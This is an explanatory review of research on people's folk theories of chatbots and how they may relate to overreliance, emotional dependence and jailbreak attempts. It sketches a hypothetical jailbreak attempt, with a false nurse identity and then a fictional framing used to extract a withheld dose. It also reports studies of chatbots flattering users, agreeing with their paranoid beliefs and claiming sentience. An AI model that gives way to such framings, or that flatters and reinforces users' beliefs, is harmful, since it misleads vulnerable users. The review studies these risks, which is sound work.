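# Folk theories of chatbots and how they shape risky use

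## What a folk theory of a chatbot is, and the three risks studied

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones today, such as ChatGPT, run on a large language model (LLM), a system that developers train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant. Few users know much about that process, so they rely on a folk theory, which is an informal, often partly unspoken explanation of how a system works that guides how they use it. Some users treat the chatbot as a database, while others treat it as an oracle, a friend, a mirror, or a person stuck behind a filter.

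Most folk theories of chatbots are probably harmless most of the time. Researchers study them because some might lead people to overreliance (accepting a chatbot's output when it is wrong or unsuited to the purpose), emotional dependence on the chatbot, or jailbreak attempts (deliberate efforts to get past its refusals). Researchers can establish what people believe much more easily than whether those beliefs cause the behaviour or only occur in the same people.

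### Folk theories, mental models and metaphors

The classic example of a folk theory concerns thermostats. For *Two theories of home heat control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people about how they heated their homes and found that many thought of the thermostat as a valve that releases heat faster the further the dial is turned. In an ordinary system, the thermostat only switches the furnace on and off, so a higher setting does not warm the room any sooner. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held the valve theory, and suggested that it may serve them quite well from day to day. He used "folk" to mean that a social group shares the theory and picks it up from everyday experience, and "theory" to mean that it covers many similar situations, allows predictions and guides behaviour.

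Later researchers kept the term but loosened its definition. In *The Algorithm and the User*, DeVito, Hancock and colleagues (2018) counted four definitions in use in human-computer interaction research. All four treat a folk theory as informal knowledge, but they differ on whether it must be intuitive or describe causes. The most useful refinement for chatbots is in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, where the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) writes that "folk" describes the style of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it. A researcher can therefore hold a folk theory alongside a technical account.

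DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, drew on cognitive science to argue that folk theories are often fragmentary, that people worry little about whether they are consistent, and that one person can hold several at once. A theory is good enough for someone if it helps them reach a goal, whether or not it is true.

A mental model is similar to a folk theory but stricter. It represents how a system behaves in enough detail that a person can work out what the system would do with a given input. It can be wrong about the machinery, just as people can work a refrigerator's controls without understanding the cooling cycle. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, tested this kind of prediction with 1,250 people and 25 ways of ranking a social media feed. Participants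 predicted best when the ranking followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as they would have. When any of those conditions failed, they did little better than guessing, even with some very simple algorithms. So people can predict a complicated system without knowing how it works inside, but only if it matches an idea they already have.

Folk theories are broader and can include beliefs about what a company wants or why a system exists. For instance, some participants in *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) took flattering replies as the chatbot's attempt to persuade them. This belief about intention may affect whom they blame without helping them predict the next reply. In practice, researchers who study chatbots often use the two terms interchangeably.

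A metaphor is a comparison that a person puts into words, such as "it's like a librarian", and it offers a partial clue to their folk theory. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter from more than 3,000 people, then used a statistical method to group them into four underlying folk theories: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box. Metaphors can also become theories. Lin gives the example of "stochastic parrots", which began as shorthand for a broad critique of large models and their harms but is now repeated by many people as a complete account of what an LLM is.

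### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

People were forming theories of chatbots before the word existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA. It is now often considered the first chatbot, although according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) Weizenbaum meant it as a platform for research on conversation between people and machines. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program scanned a typed sentence for keywords, split the sentence according to a template, and put the pieces back together with a stock phrase. "I am" followed by anything could become "How long have you been" followed by the same words. If the program found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

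Weizenbaum made ELIZA talk like a psychotherapist because a therapist can hold a conversation without showing any knowledge of the subject. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a purpose in asking. ELIZA's users likewise credited the program with knowledge and insight that, as Weizenbaum pointed out, they had supplied themselves.

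In the best-known story about ELIZA, Weizenbaum's secretary, trying the program for the first time, asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* repeats the story, along with Weizenbaum's 1976 remark that brief exposure could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because it rests on Weizenbaum's later recollection. It also doesn't show what the secretary believed about the program, since people want privacy when writing in a diary too.

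Systematic research on folk theories of algorithms came much later, and it began with social media. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 62.5% did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. When a friend's posts went missing, participants often mistook the algorithm's filtering for the friend's decision to leave them out. A later interview study by Eslami and other researchers, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), identified ten folk theories of the feed and found that users made plans based on them.

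Researchers now study folk theories of chatbots too. In *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) ran focus groups and found that laypeople build their theories by interpreting terms like "machine learning", trying the chatbot out, and comparing it with familiar objects. Unlike a news feed, a chatbot also makes statements about itself, which users can take as evidence of how it works.

### How a present-day chatbot produces an answer

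Judging these beliefs takes some knowledge of how a chatbot works. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes development in stages. In the first, pre-training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model over weeks or months, and the model learns to estimate which token (a word or a piece of one) is likely to come next. The model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, hold what it learns. They are not a table of stored answers, although a model can reproduce some passages from its training text word for word.

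After pre-training, a model is good at continuing text but is not yet a good assistant. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it on examples of good replies and reward outputs that people prefer. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes largely from this stage. Lin argues that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so no unchanged original remains underneath. Many people instead picture this stage as a filter added to a neutral machine.

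Some chatbots do have real filters. Lin gives the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, where some of the political censorship is in the weights and some comes from separate software in the official app, which can interrupt or overwrite a reply. A user who watches an answer disappear halfway through has seen a filter at work. When a model's weights are not public, outsiders usually cannot tell which mechanism produced a refusal.

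When someone types a question, the model receives one long text, called the context, which contains the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever else the product adds. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Many recent models also generate reasoning steps before the final answer. Chatting does not change the model's weights, and the model can use earlier parts of a conversation only while they remain in the context.

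Memory between conversations is a separate feature that saves notes or old chats outside the model and copies some of them into later contexts. Some people overestimate this memory and others underestimate it. One user in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) asked a chatbot to repeat instructions from an earlier exchange that it had no access to. A participant in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that memory lasts only within a single dialogue window. That is true of some products and settings, but not of ChatGPT with memory switched on. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's stored memory and found that only 84 followed an explicit request to remember something. The study searched for words such as "remember" and "store", so it may have missed requests worded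 differently, but the gap between 84 and 2,050 is very large.

Finally, many chatbots can search the web or use other tools. The software adds the search results to the context, and the model uses them to write its reply. Lin cites a test on which this retrieval improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, an older model, by 32.6% to 49%. The model still writes the reply in its own words, however, and can misreport a page. The theory that a chatbot "looks answers up" may therefore be true of one reply and false of the next, even in the same app.

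### The three risks and how researchers measure them

Overreliance differs from trust because it is a behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adopting a system's output when that output is wrong, or handing over a task that the person should have kept. The paper mentions lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that an LLM had made up. Trust may well encourage overreliance, but someone who trusts a system can still check its answers, and someone who distrusts it can still accept one when short of time. A survey question about trust therefore doesn't measure overreliance.

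The usual measure needs questions with known answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), for example, participants used ChatGPT to answer questions that researchers could mark right or wrong, and rated their own confidence. Researchers can then count how often people accept a wrong answer. Careful researchers also count how often people reject a right one, because otherwise a warning that makes people distrust everything would look like a success. The method works less well for advice about a marriage or a career, where nobody knows the right answer.

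Emotional dependence means a need for a chatbot's emotional support that is distressing or hard to control. Liking a chatbot or using one every day doesn't qualify. Ibrahim and colleagues draw a related distinction between a single failure of judgment and a pattern that develops with extended use, and they worry that attachment to a chatbot could displace human relationships. Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires that ask people how far they agree with statements about, for example, feeling upset when the chatbot is unavailable or failing to cut down. Many studies also measure loneliness, time spent with other people and hours of use. Usage records are more exact than memory, but someone who uses a chatbot for two hours a day may be dependent on it or may just be working on a long coding project.

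A jailbreak attempt is a user's deliberate effort to make a chatbot produce what its developer has trained it to refuse. Researchers can search chat logs for typical tactics, such as a false identity or a fictional frame, but these don't establish intent, since a novelist may use the same words innocently. Researchers can also ask about intent in surveys and interviews, but they then rely on people remembering it and being willing to admit it. Security researchers often report how many of their own test attacks succeed, which measures a model's defences but not how often ordinary users attempt jailbreaks.

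### One question about a medicine

Ruth, a hypothetical patient, takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure and has hurt her back. She asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen as well. It gives a fluent, reassuring reply that a few doses should be fine, but declines to name a maximum dose for her and suggests asking a pharmacist. Ruth also has kidney disease, which makes the combination riskier, but she didn't mention it and the chatbot didn't ask.

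Suppose Ruth thinks the chatbot looks answers up. Eight of the people interviewed for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) similarly pictured ChatGPT as a kind of super searcher. Ruth may assume the reply summarizes the official leaflet and take the ibuprofen without reading the leaflet itself. That would be overreliance, but the same belief could also prompt her to ask for the source and open it, which might protect her.

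Now suppose she thinks the chatbot cares about her. She reads the line about the pharmacist as concern. She writes back that her heart frightens her and gets a kind reply. The next evening she returns to the chatbot instead of phoning her sister, as she once would have. Two evenings don't amount to emotional dependence, but they may have been the start of it if she finds some months later that she can't calm down without the chatbot and hates that.

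Ruth might instead think that the chatbot is hiding the real answer, and try to get past its refusal. She writes that she is a nurse, and when that fails, she asks for a story in which a doctor names the dose. This is a jailbreak attempt, even though she only wants relief for her back. The model may well be able to produce a correct figure that its training led it to withhold. But the figure she gets could still be wrong, and a dose meant for a fictional patient doesn't account for Ruth's kidneys.

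She could also do any of these things without holding the matching belief, because her back hurts and the pharmacy is shut. Three research terms help to separate the possibilities. A correlation means that two things vary together. For instance, people who believe more strongly that a chatbot cares might also report more dependence, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether the belief led to the dependence, the dependence to the belief, or loneliness to both. Random assignment means that chance decides which participants receive, say, a particular description of the chatbot. If the groups later differ by more than luck would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the description. Mediation means that a cause works through a step in between, as when a description changes a belief and the belief then changes behaviour. It is hard to prove because researchers who randomly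 assign the description have not randomly assigned the belief.

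## Theories of how a belief about a chatbot could change behaviour

Each version of Ruth's story begins with a belief and ends with a risky action, but that order may be wrong. She might respond to the chatbot's friendly manner without believing anything odd about it, or play along as she would with a character in a novel. Her belief might also grow out of the conversation, as her messages and the chatbot's replies reinforce each other. Different explanations can hold for different people, or for one person at different times. What would help depends on which explanation applies, because correcting a belief changes behaviour only if the belief was contributing to it.

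### False beliefs as a cause of misuse

The simplest explanation is that people misuse chatbots because they are mistaken about them. In Lin's view, a folk theory typically takes one true feature of LLMs and treats it as an account of the whole system. He describes six misconceptions: that LLMs are just autocomplete, that they produce the average of the internet, that they only repeat their training data, that they remember either everything or nothing about a user, that their safety training is a removable filter, and that they either think like humans or understand nothing at all.

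A chatbot does write by predicting one token after another, as the "just autocomplete" theory holds, but this doesn't show how much the finished product can do. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, an early system that let a language model query genetics databases. It was still predicting tokens, yet it scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin also disputes the "average of the internet" theory, arguing that a model learns a wide range of possible continuations and that the bland ones users often see largely reflect the developer's choices. Someone who dismisses chatbots as autocomplete may be well protected against overreliance, but they may also reject good advice or be unprepared for how persuasive a chatbot can be.

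People have some reason to believe that a chatbot remembers nothing, since the model's weights are fixed, or that it remembers everything, since many products save notes. Either belief could lead to trouble. Ruth may have left out her kidney disease because she had mentioned it in the spring and assumed that the chatbot had learned it. Someone who believes that the chatbot remembers nothing might type in a secret that the product then stores. Lin suggests asking where a particular product stores information and how it reuses it, instead of asking "does it remember me?"

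Lin traces the last pair of errors to a confusion between competence and agency. Some people see a chatbot do a task well and conclude that it must have beliefs, goals or feelings. Others conclude that it cannot understand anything because it has no body and was trained to predict text. Lin suggests that both groups ask which tasks the system performs reliably, since neither conclusion follows from how well or fluently it writes.

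Lin's taxonomy is a useful list of possible causes, but he argues for the consequences of each error without testing them. Most of those consequences also concern people who evaluate, build or regulate LLMs, not ordinary users. One of his examples suggests that behaviour can change while beliefs stay the same. In a 2024 trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI made separate assessments, which the AI then combined. Accuracy rose to 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. In Lin's account, the researchers had reorganised the work, and he doesn't mention any attempt to change what the doctors thought an LLM was.

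If false beliefs cause misuse, changing a belief in a randomly chosen group should change what that group does. Framing experiments try to change beliefs by describing the same chatbot to people in different ways.

### Dennett's three stances

Someone who says "it thinks I'm a beginner" may not be offering a theory of what the chatbot is. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses a chess computer to distinguish three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, a person works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would be hopeless for predicting a chess move but is good for predicting a breakdown, such as one caused by someone pulling out the plug. From the design stance, a person assumes that the parts will do what they are supposed to do, as typists once expected a bell near the end of each line.

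A person who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent with information and goals, and asks what such an agent would do next. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human player's best hope of winning was to treat the computer rather like an intelligent opponent. He saw this as a practical choice that leaves open whether the computer really has beliefs. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine and the physical stance when repairing it.

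So talk of what a chatbot "wants" or "knows" is weak evidence of a misconception. People who take the intentional stance can still be misled, because they assume the system is well designed for the goals they ascribe to it. Ruth might reason that anyone who knew about her kidneys and wished her well would warn her. If she took the design stance, she would ask whether the spring conversation was in the chatbot's context. If it wasn't, the missing warning gives her no information about whether the tablets are safe.

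*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that treating a thermostat as if it wanted a warm room is a harmless shortcut, but that an LLM's replies are sophisticated enough to sustain the idea that it wants things long after that idea has stopped being just a convenience. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) adds that users may come to expect empathy from chatbots in sensitive conversations about health or sexuality, although chatbots do not dependably provide it in practice.

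### Experience and intelligence

People can use Dennett's stance to attribute beliefs and goals to something without taking a view on whether it has feelings. He imagined explorers using it to predict the behaviour of creatures on a distant planet, and called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because the explorers need not assume the creatures share any human hopes or pleasures. Psychologists make a similar distinction when they study how people attribute minds. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish experience, which covers feelings such as pain and pleasure, from a second dimension that covers capacities such as planning and communication. Psychologists often call the second dimension agency, though many chatbot studies focus more narrowly on intelligence, the capacity to reason and know. People can attribute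 a lot of one dimension to a chatbot and very little of the other.

Believing that a chatbot is highly intelligent should predict overreliance, because it gives people a reason to accept the chatbot's answers. People who think it has feelings have a reason to believe that it cares about them, so that belief should predict emotional dependence. A researcher who combines both beliefs into a single "mind" score could miss either link. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's answers to general knowledge questions better than seeing it as conscious did. This fits the prediction about overreliance, but it doesn't test the one about emotional dependence.

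### Social responses without belief

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and other researchers developed the idea that "computers are social actors", meaning that people apply social rules to computers even when they know they are dealing with machines. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reports experiments in which experienced computer users judged a computer's praise of another as more valid and friendlier than its self-praise, as they might with human speakers. They also treated different voices as distinct agents.

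*Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed a series of such experiments. People were polite to computers and returned their favours. They also thought a television set presented as a specialist offered better content than one presented as a generalist. Nass and Moon argued that people have practised social habits so thoroughly that a few cues trigger them, without any thought about whether the habits suit a machine. They argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results.

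If this also holds for chatbots, a warm tone or a human-sounding voice could change what people do without changing what they say they believe, and telling them they are talking to a machine would achieve little. Freire and colleagues expect LLMs to have this effect. They compare sensing a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, and suggest that people may respond as if the mind were there even when they know it isn't.

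The older experiments, however, measured brief courtesies, which may be very different from relying on a machine for comfort every night. It is also hard to show that someone doesn't believe a chatbot has a mind, because people may hold attitudes they don't report. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, describes a user who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious but feels guilty after insulting one. That guilt could come from habit or from a belief the user would not admit to, and a questionnaire can't easily show which.

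In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 people who used either ChatGPT or the companion chatbot Replika for more than three hours a week, and interviewed 30. Some had formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had "real" human qualities such as sentience, a combination the researchers call "bounded personhood". This counts against the theory that people become attached because they wrongly think the chatbot feels something. The theory may still hold for some users, since those who fear ridicule may understate what they believe, and deep attachment is not necessarily dependence.

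### Make-believe

Some philosophers compare chatbot users to readers who cry over characters they know are invented. In *Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds* (2026), Tom Roberts proposes that people often make-believe that a chatbot is an agent with thoughts and experiences. Unlike readers of a novel, users help write this fiction and appear in it. It also mixes the imaginary with the real, because a chatbot can discuss today's news. In a University of Exeter statement about the research, Roberts uses this idea to explain why people who enjoy a chatbot's company have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off.

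Shevlin (2024), in *All too human?*, calls anthropomorphism "ironic" when people don't mean it literally and "unironic" when they do, with a range in between. He thinks someone who is convinced that Replika returns their love may be more likely to neglect human friends than someone who treats it as a kind of video game. As evidence that many users are sincere, he cites the distress in early 2023 when Replika suspended erotic role play and one user wrote that the company had taken away their best friend. He also cites Blake Lemoine, who lost his job at Google after claiming that its LaMDA model was sentient.

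Lemoine's case is persuasive evidence that Lemoine himself was not just playing a game, since few people would give up a job for one. The Replika case is less clear, because people also grieve for television characters they know are fictional. Still, the Replika users' grief fits poorly with Roberts's description of users who reset their chatbots without feeling uneasy.

People who treat a chatbot as make-believe could still come to harm. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless but has meaning within a game of make-believe, and that people can still gain knowledge of the world from it. If so, they can presumably pick up errors too. Someone could know that a chatbot nurse is fictional and still take ibuprofen on its advice. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) accepts that the comparison with fiction offers insight,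 but argues that it does not resolve the ethical concerns, which include emotional dependency and delusion.

People engaged in make-believe, unlike those acting out of social habit, should be able to step out of it. If a researcher asks a pretending user a serious question about the chatbot, the user should answer correctly and, when something important is at stake, act on that answer. Someone acting out of habit might give the same correct answer but carry on as before. A reminder would not correct a false belief in either case, because neither user has one, although it might interrupt the pretence.

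### Beliefs that grow during a conversation

A chatbot's replies depend on what the user has written, so a user's theory about the chatbot can change the evidence for that theory. *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools* (2025) examined four LLM chatbots and found that social and emotional cues in a user's messages made human-like expressions in the replies more common. Similarly, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of people in difficulty and found that chatbots were 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience shortly after a user expressed romantic interest.

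Dohnány and colleagues call the wider process "bidirectional belief amplification". A user states a worry or a hope, and the chatbot tends to agree, partly because developers train models on human ratings and people like to hear that they are right. The user takes the agreement as independent confirmation and writes back with more confidence. The new message joins the context and makes further agreement more likely. The belief may be about the chatbot itself, such as how much it cares, or about something else, such as a plot by colleagues.

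To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations between two copies of the model GPT-4o-mini, one playing a user and the other a chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering why their team hadn't invited them to lunch. A third copy scored every message for paranoia. The user's score predicted the chatbot's next score (regression coefficient 0.450), and the chatbot's score predicted the user's (0.374).

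This shows that the loop can occur between two programs, but it is weak evidence of how often it occurs in people, which the researchers acknowledge nobody knows. They had also instructed the simulated chatbots to play particular characters, some of which reinforced paranoia, so part of the effect was built in.

If the loop is common, beliefs and risky use should rise together over long conversations, and each should predict later increases in the other. A one-off survey couldn't show which came first. A ten-minute experiment might find nothing because the loop would have no time to develop.

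### When a belief counts as a misconception

Some beliefs about chatbots are easy to check. A developer can look up whether its product saves old conversations, so a user who is wrong about that has a misconception. It is much harder to settle whether a chatbot is conscious. Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is, and Lin treats LLMs as lacking consciousness. Shevlin also thinks it highly unlikely that existing chatbots are conscious, but he calls the foundation for such claims fragile because researchers still disagree about what consciousness is. He points out that "anthropomorphism", as normally used, already implies that attributing the human trait is a mistake.

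*Deflating Deflationism* (Keeling, Grzankowski and colleagues, 2025) divides the debate into "inflationist" views, on which at least some attributions of mental states to LLMs are warranted, and "deflationist" views, which are more sceptical and often come with warnings about misplaced trust. Many commentators argue about one capacity at a time. A person could reasonably hold that a chatbot has something like beliefs about chess but feels nothing.

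People who call a chatbot conscious may not always believe it. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could lie behind the statement. A company might hint that its chatbot has feelings to attract customers, a survey respondent might give the answer that seems expected, and a member of a Replika forum might be showing loyalty to the group. Others might be imagining it for fun, or treating chatbots as conscious as a precaution without judging that they are. Full beliefs appear only towards the end of Peters's list, and range from ones that respond to evidence to delusions. A single survey question can't separate these attitudes, which would probably lead to very different behaviour.

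Someone can also sincerely believe that a chatbot is conscious without being unreasonable. People normally judge whether someone is conscious by their behaviour, so a first-time user who knows little about AI may conclude from a fluent conversation that the chatbot is conscious. Peters counts this belief as unbiased if the user would change their mind when shown new evidence.

Peters goes further and argues that some irrational beliefs are "epistemically innocent", a term he takes from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. Such a belief must significantly help its holder gain, keep or use knowledge, and the holder must have no available belief that is less irrational and would bring the same benefit. Peters imagines a very isolated person who thinks that a chatbot understands them and keeps telling it their life story, which helps them hold on to their memories and sense of who they are. He does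 not excuse people who believe in chatbot consciousness because they find it more entertaining, or trained developers who ignore the evidence. He also accepts that the harms of a delusion may vastly outweigh its benefits. His case for the benefits relies largely on research about other delusions, so it remains unclear whether chatbot users gain them.

It makes sense to reserve "misconception" for beliefs that known facts contradict, such as errors about memory or training, and to call a belief in chatbot consciousness unsupported by current evidence. Whether a belief is false is also separate from whether it is risky. A user who correctly believes that a chatbot can search the web may stop checking its answers, while someone who wrongly believes that it enjoys their jokes may come to no harm.

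### Five beliefs and the behaviour they predict

The predictions below concern how a belief affects behaviour, whether or not the belief is true. Most of the beliefs could also make people more careful. The clearest example is the belief that a chatbot is a mirror. Someone who thinks it only reflects their own ideas ought to discount its agreement, but they might instead mistake the reflection for insight. Dohnány and colleagues describe a "single-person echo chamber", where users encounter their own interpretations, amplified, and mistake them for an outside opinion. The table uses this riskier reading. The belief that there is a person behind a filter is a more human-like version of the removable filter on Lin's list.

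All five predictions are about tendencies, so the findings in the last column would refute a prediction only if they held across many users.

| Belief about the chatbot | Risky behaviour it would predict | Finding that would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Database or oracle | Overreliance: accepting wrong answers without checking them | People whom researchers lead to hold this belief accept no more wrong answers than other people do |
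| Friend | Emotional dependence: needing the chatbot's support and feeling distress without it | The belief appears only after the dependence, or weakening the belief leaves the dependence unchanged |
| Mirror | Overreliance on agreement: treating an echo of one's own idea as independent confirmation | People who hold this belief discount the chatbot's agreement more than other people do |
| Conscious being | Emotional dependence, including reluctance to leave the chatbot for fear of hurting it | Similar users who deny that the chatbot can feel become just as dependent |
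| Person behind a filter | Jailbreak attempts meant to reach or free the hidden person | People who hold this belief make no more attempts than others, or continue at the same rate after giving it up |

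## Interviews and focus groups on what people think chatbots are

To find out whether people hold beliefs like the five in the table, researchers can ask them to explain a chatbot in their own words. Li and colleagues did this in focus groups. Their participants' folk theories covered three areas: where a chatbot gets its knowledge and how it works, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect from it.

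The participants built these theories from technical terms, their own experiments and analogies, and interviews by other researchers suggest how each of these can mislead people. The term "machine learning", for example, might lead someone to assume that a chatbot learns from the person it is talking to. In interviews by Manoli and colleagues, 4 of 15 ChatGPT users and 8 of 15 Replika users believed that their conversations helped the chatbot learn and develop. They may be partly right, because a company can train a later model on users' chats, but the conversation itself doesn't change the model's weights. One of the ChatGPT users called it "an advanced, more specialized version of Google". The analogy fits his use fairly well, but a chatbot writes new text instead of pointing to existing pages as a search engine does.

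Li and colleagues also found that people's theories shaped their strategies for using chatbots, but this finding rests on what participants said in a discussion.

Open questions let people describe beliefs that no researcher would have thought to put in a questionnaire. But a few dozen volunteers rarely resemble the public, so measuring how common a belief is takes a survey. Interviews and focus groups also can't isolate a belief's effects, because nobody has assigned the belief at random. Some participants may not have had a theory until the interviewer asked for one.

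### Databases, search engines and mistakes

Many people think chatbots look things up. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) examined how U.S. women used chatbots for information about sexual and reproductive health. Many participants were unsure how the chatbots produced their answers, and they often assumed that the software rephrased online sources or searched databases. Both assumptions are reasonable, because the replies read like summaries and some chatbots do search the web. Some participants made the more harmful mistake of thinking that the company collected only their prompts or conversations, and no other personal or technical data.

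Ruth's belief that a chatbot looks things up could have led her either to trust its answer or to check it. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), found some of both. Interviewees took cited and linked sources as assurance that an answer was accurate. They tended to verify an answer only when it contradicted their assumptions or the stakes were high, and they disagreed on the best way to do so. The chatbot's answer about ibuprofen was what Ruth hoped to hear, so only the stakes could have prompted her to check it, and she may not have known how high they were.

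CNTI's interviewees used chatbots again despite past errors. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 people, held 12 interviews, and found a similar pattern. People grew more cautious after a chatbot gave them deceptive information, by which the researchers mean false or misleading output, intentional or not. But their trust grew when they saw advantages in using the technology.

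How people interpret a chatbot's mistake also depends on the theory they already hold, and the mistake can strengthen that theory. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro on how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. Those with a background in computer science or long experience of LLMs treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord. They found this uncanny, and it made them more afraid of AI in general.

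### Where users think their data goes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, for *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. In each interview, which lasted about an hour, the participant used a fake identity to look for a New York hotel room with Google's Gemini, which was connected to Google Hotels, and with ChatGPT, which was connected to the travel company Expedia. The researchers stopped participants just before they submitted the booking. Participants then drew the route they thought their information had taken, explaining it aloud as they drew.

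Their drawings of Gemini differed widely:

- Four people drew Gemini as the key player, which handled the booking itself and exchanged information with Google.
- Four drew it as a medium that merely passed their details to Google, which then made the booking.
- Four treated Gemini and Google as the same thing.
- Nine drew it as an agent that sent their details straight to the hotel service, and left Google as a company out of the picture.

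All 21 participants drew ChatGPT as an agent that dealt directly with Expedia, and left out OpenAI, the company that runs ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues considered all four kinds of drawing incomplete or inaccurate.

People who held the same theory could still reach opposite conclusions. A man and a woman who both saw Gemini and Google as a single entity judged Gemini by what they thought of Google. He refused to give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy. She wasn't very worried about sharing hers, because she already knew Google.

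Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to the simpler picture people had of ChatGPT, helped by an Expedia icon that showed where their details were going. The icon may well have reassured people, but the results for individual participants count against the simpler picture as an explanation. Nine people drew both chatbots as agents, yet eight of them worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. Something other than how people drew the chatbots must have made much of the difference. It could have been Google's reputation, or that ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's own site to finish the booking.

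### Children and carers

One of the early studies of children took place in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release. For *Testing, Socializing, Exploring*, Belghith, Mahdavi Goloujeh and colleagues (2024) ran nine focus groups at a science museum in the United States with 24 children aged 10 to 14. Most of the children were girls, and 18 had never taken a computer science course. Each group of two to four spent 10 to 15 minutes asking ChatGPT whatever they liked while the researchers recorded their prompts and their conversation with one another.

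Belghith and colleagues saw the children approach ChatGPT in three ways: testing what it knew and could do, treating it as a peer, and exploring the essays, poems and jokes it produced. These categories apply to parts of a session rather than to individual children, so the same child could quiz ChatGPT like a machine and then chat to it as a peer. This fits the idea that one person can hold several folk theories at once.

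However, the researchers may have encouraged the social approach by introducing ChatGPT as a chatbot that "can hold conversations just like humans". Children may also have copied guesses they heard from one another. The study used GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than today's, so it is mainly useful as a record of how children approached an early chatbot.

Adults also have mixed expectations of chatbots. *The Future of AI Support in Health Care* (Huang and Ho, 2025) reports on six focus groups in Singapore with informal carers of older adults. The carers had expectations about what a chatbot should do, how it should relate to them, and how it would fit into its wider social and technical setting. They generally expected help with information and practical tasks. A carer can expect all this without any theory of how a chatbot produces its answers, so asking people what a chatbot is for may get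 quite different responses from asking how it works.

### From tool to confidant

A person's idea of what a chatbot is for can also change without their noticing. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 adults in the United States who used LLMs at least weekly for their mental or emotional health. All 18 gave an initial interview. Over six months, eight kept a diary for four weeks, seven joined focus groups and eight gave a final interview.

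Most participants had started with ordinary tasks, such as schoolwork or planning, and drifted towards personal matters. One couldn't remember how it had begun, and noticed only when they wondered "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Some of these participants seem to have confided in the chatbot before they thought of it as a friend, which doesn't fit well with the theory that people decide it is a friend first and then confide in it.

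Some participants who described the chatbot as a friend did so half-heartedly. A remote worker with few outside contacts relied on the chatbot Claude as "my pseudo friend". Another participant wished for somebody to talk to but had only "a bot". Participants often used chatbots for practical reasons. Therapy was expensive or hard to find, friends got tired of hearing about problems, and a chatbot was available at any hour and didn't seem to judge them.

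Many also knew about the risks, including dependency and one-sided agreement, and kept using chatbots. It is hard to see how correcting a belief would help them. The remote worker had already said "pseudo", and learning how an LLM works doesn't help someone pay for a $200 therapy session they can't afford.

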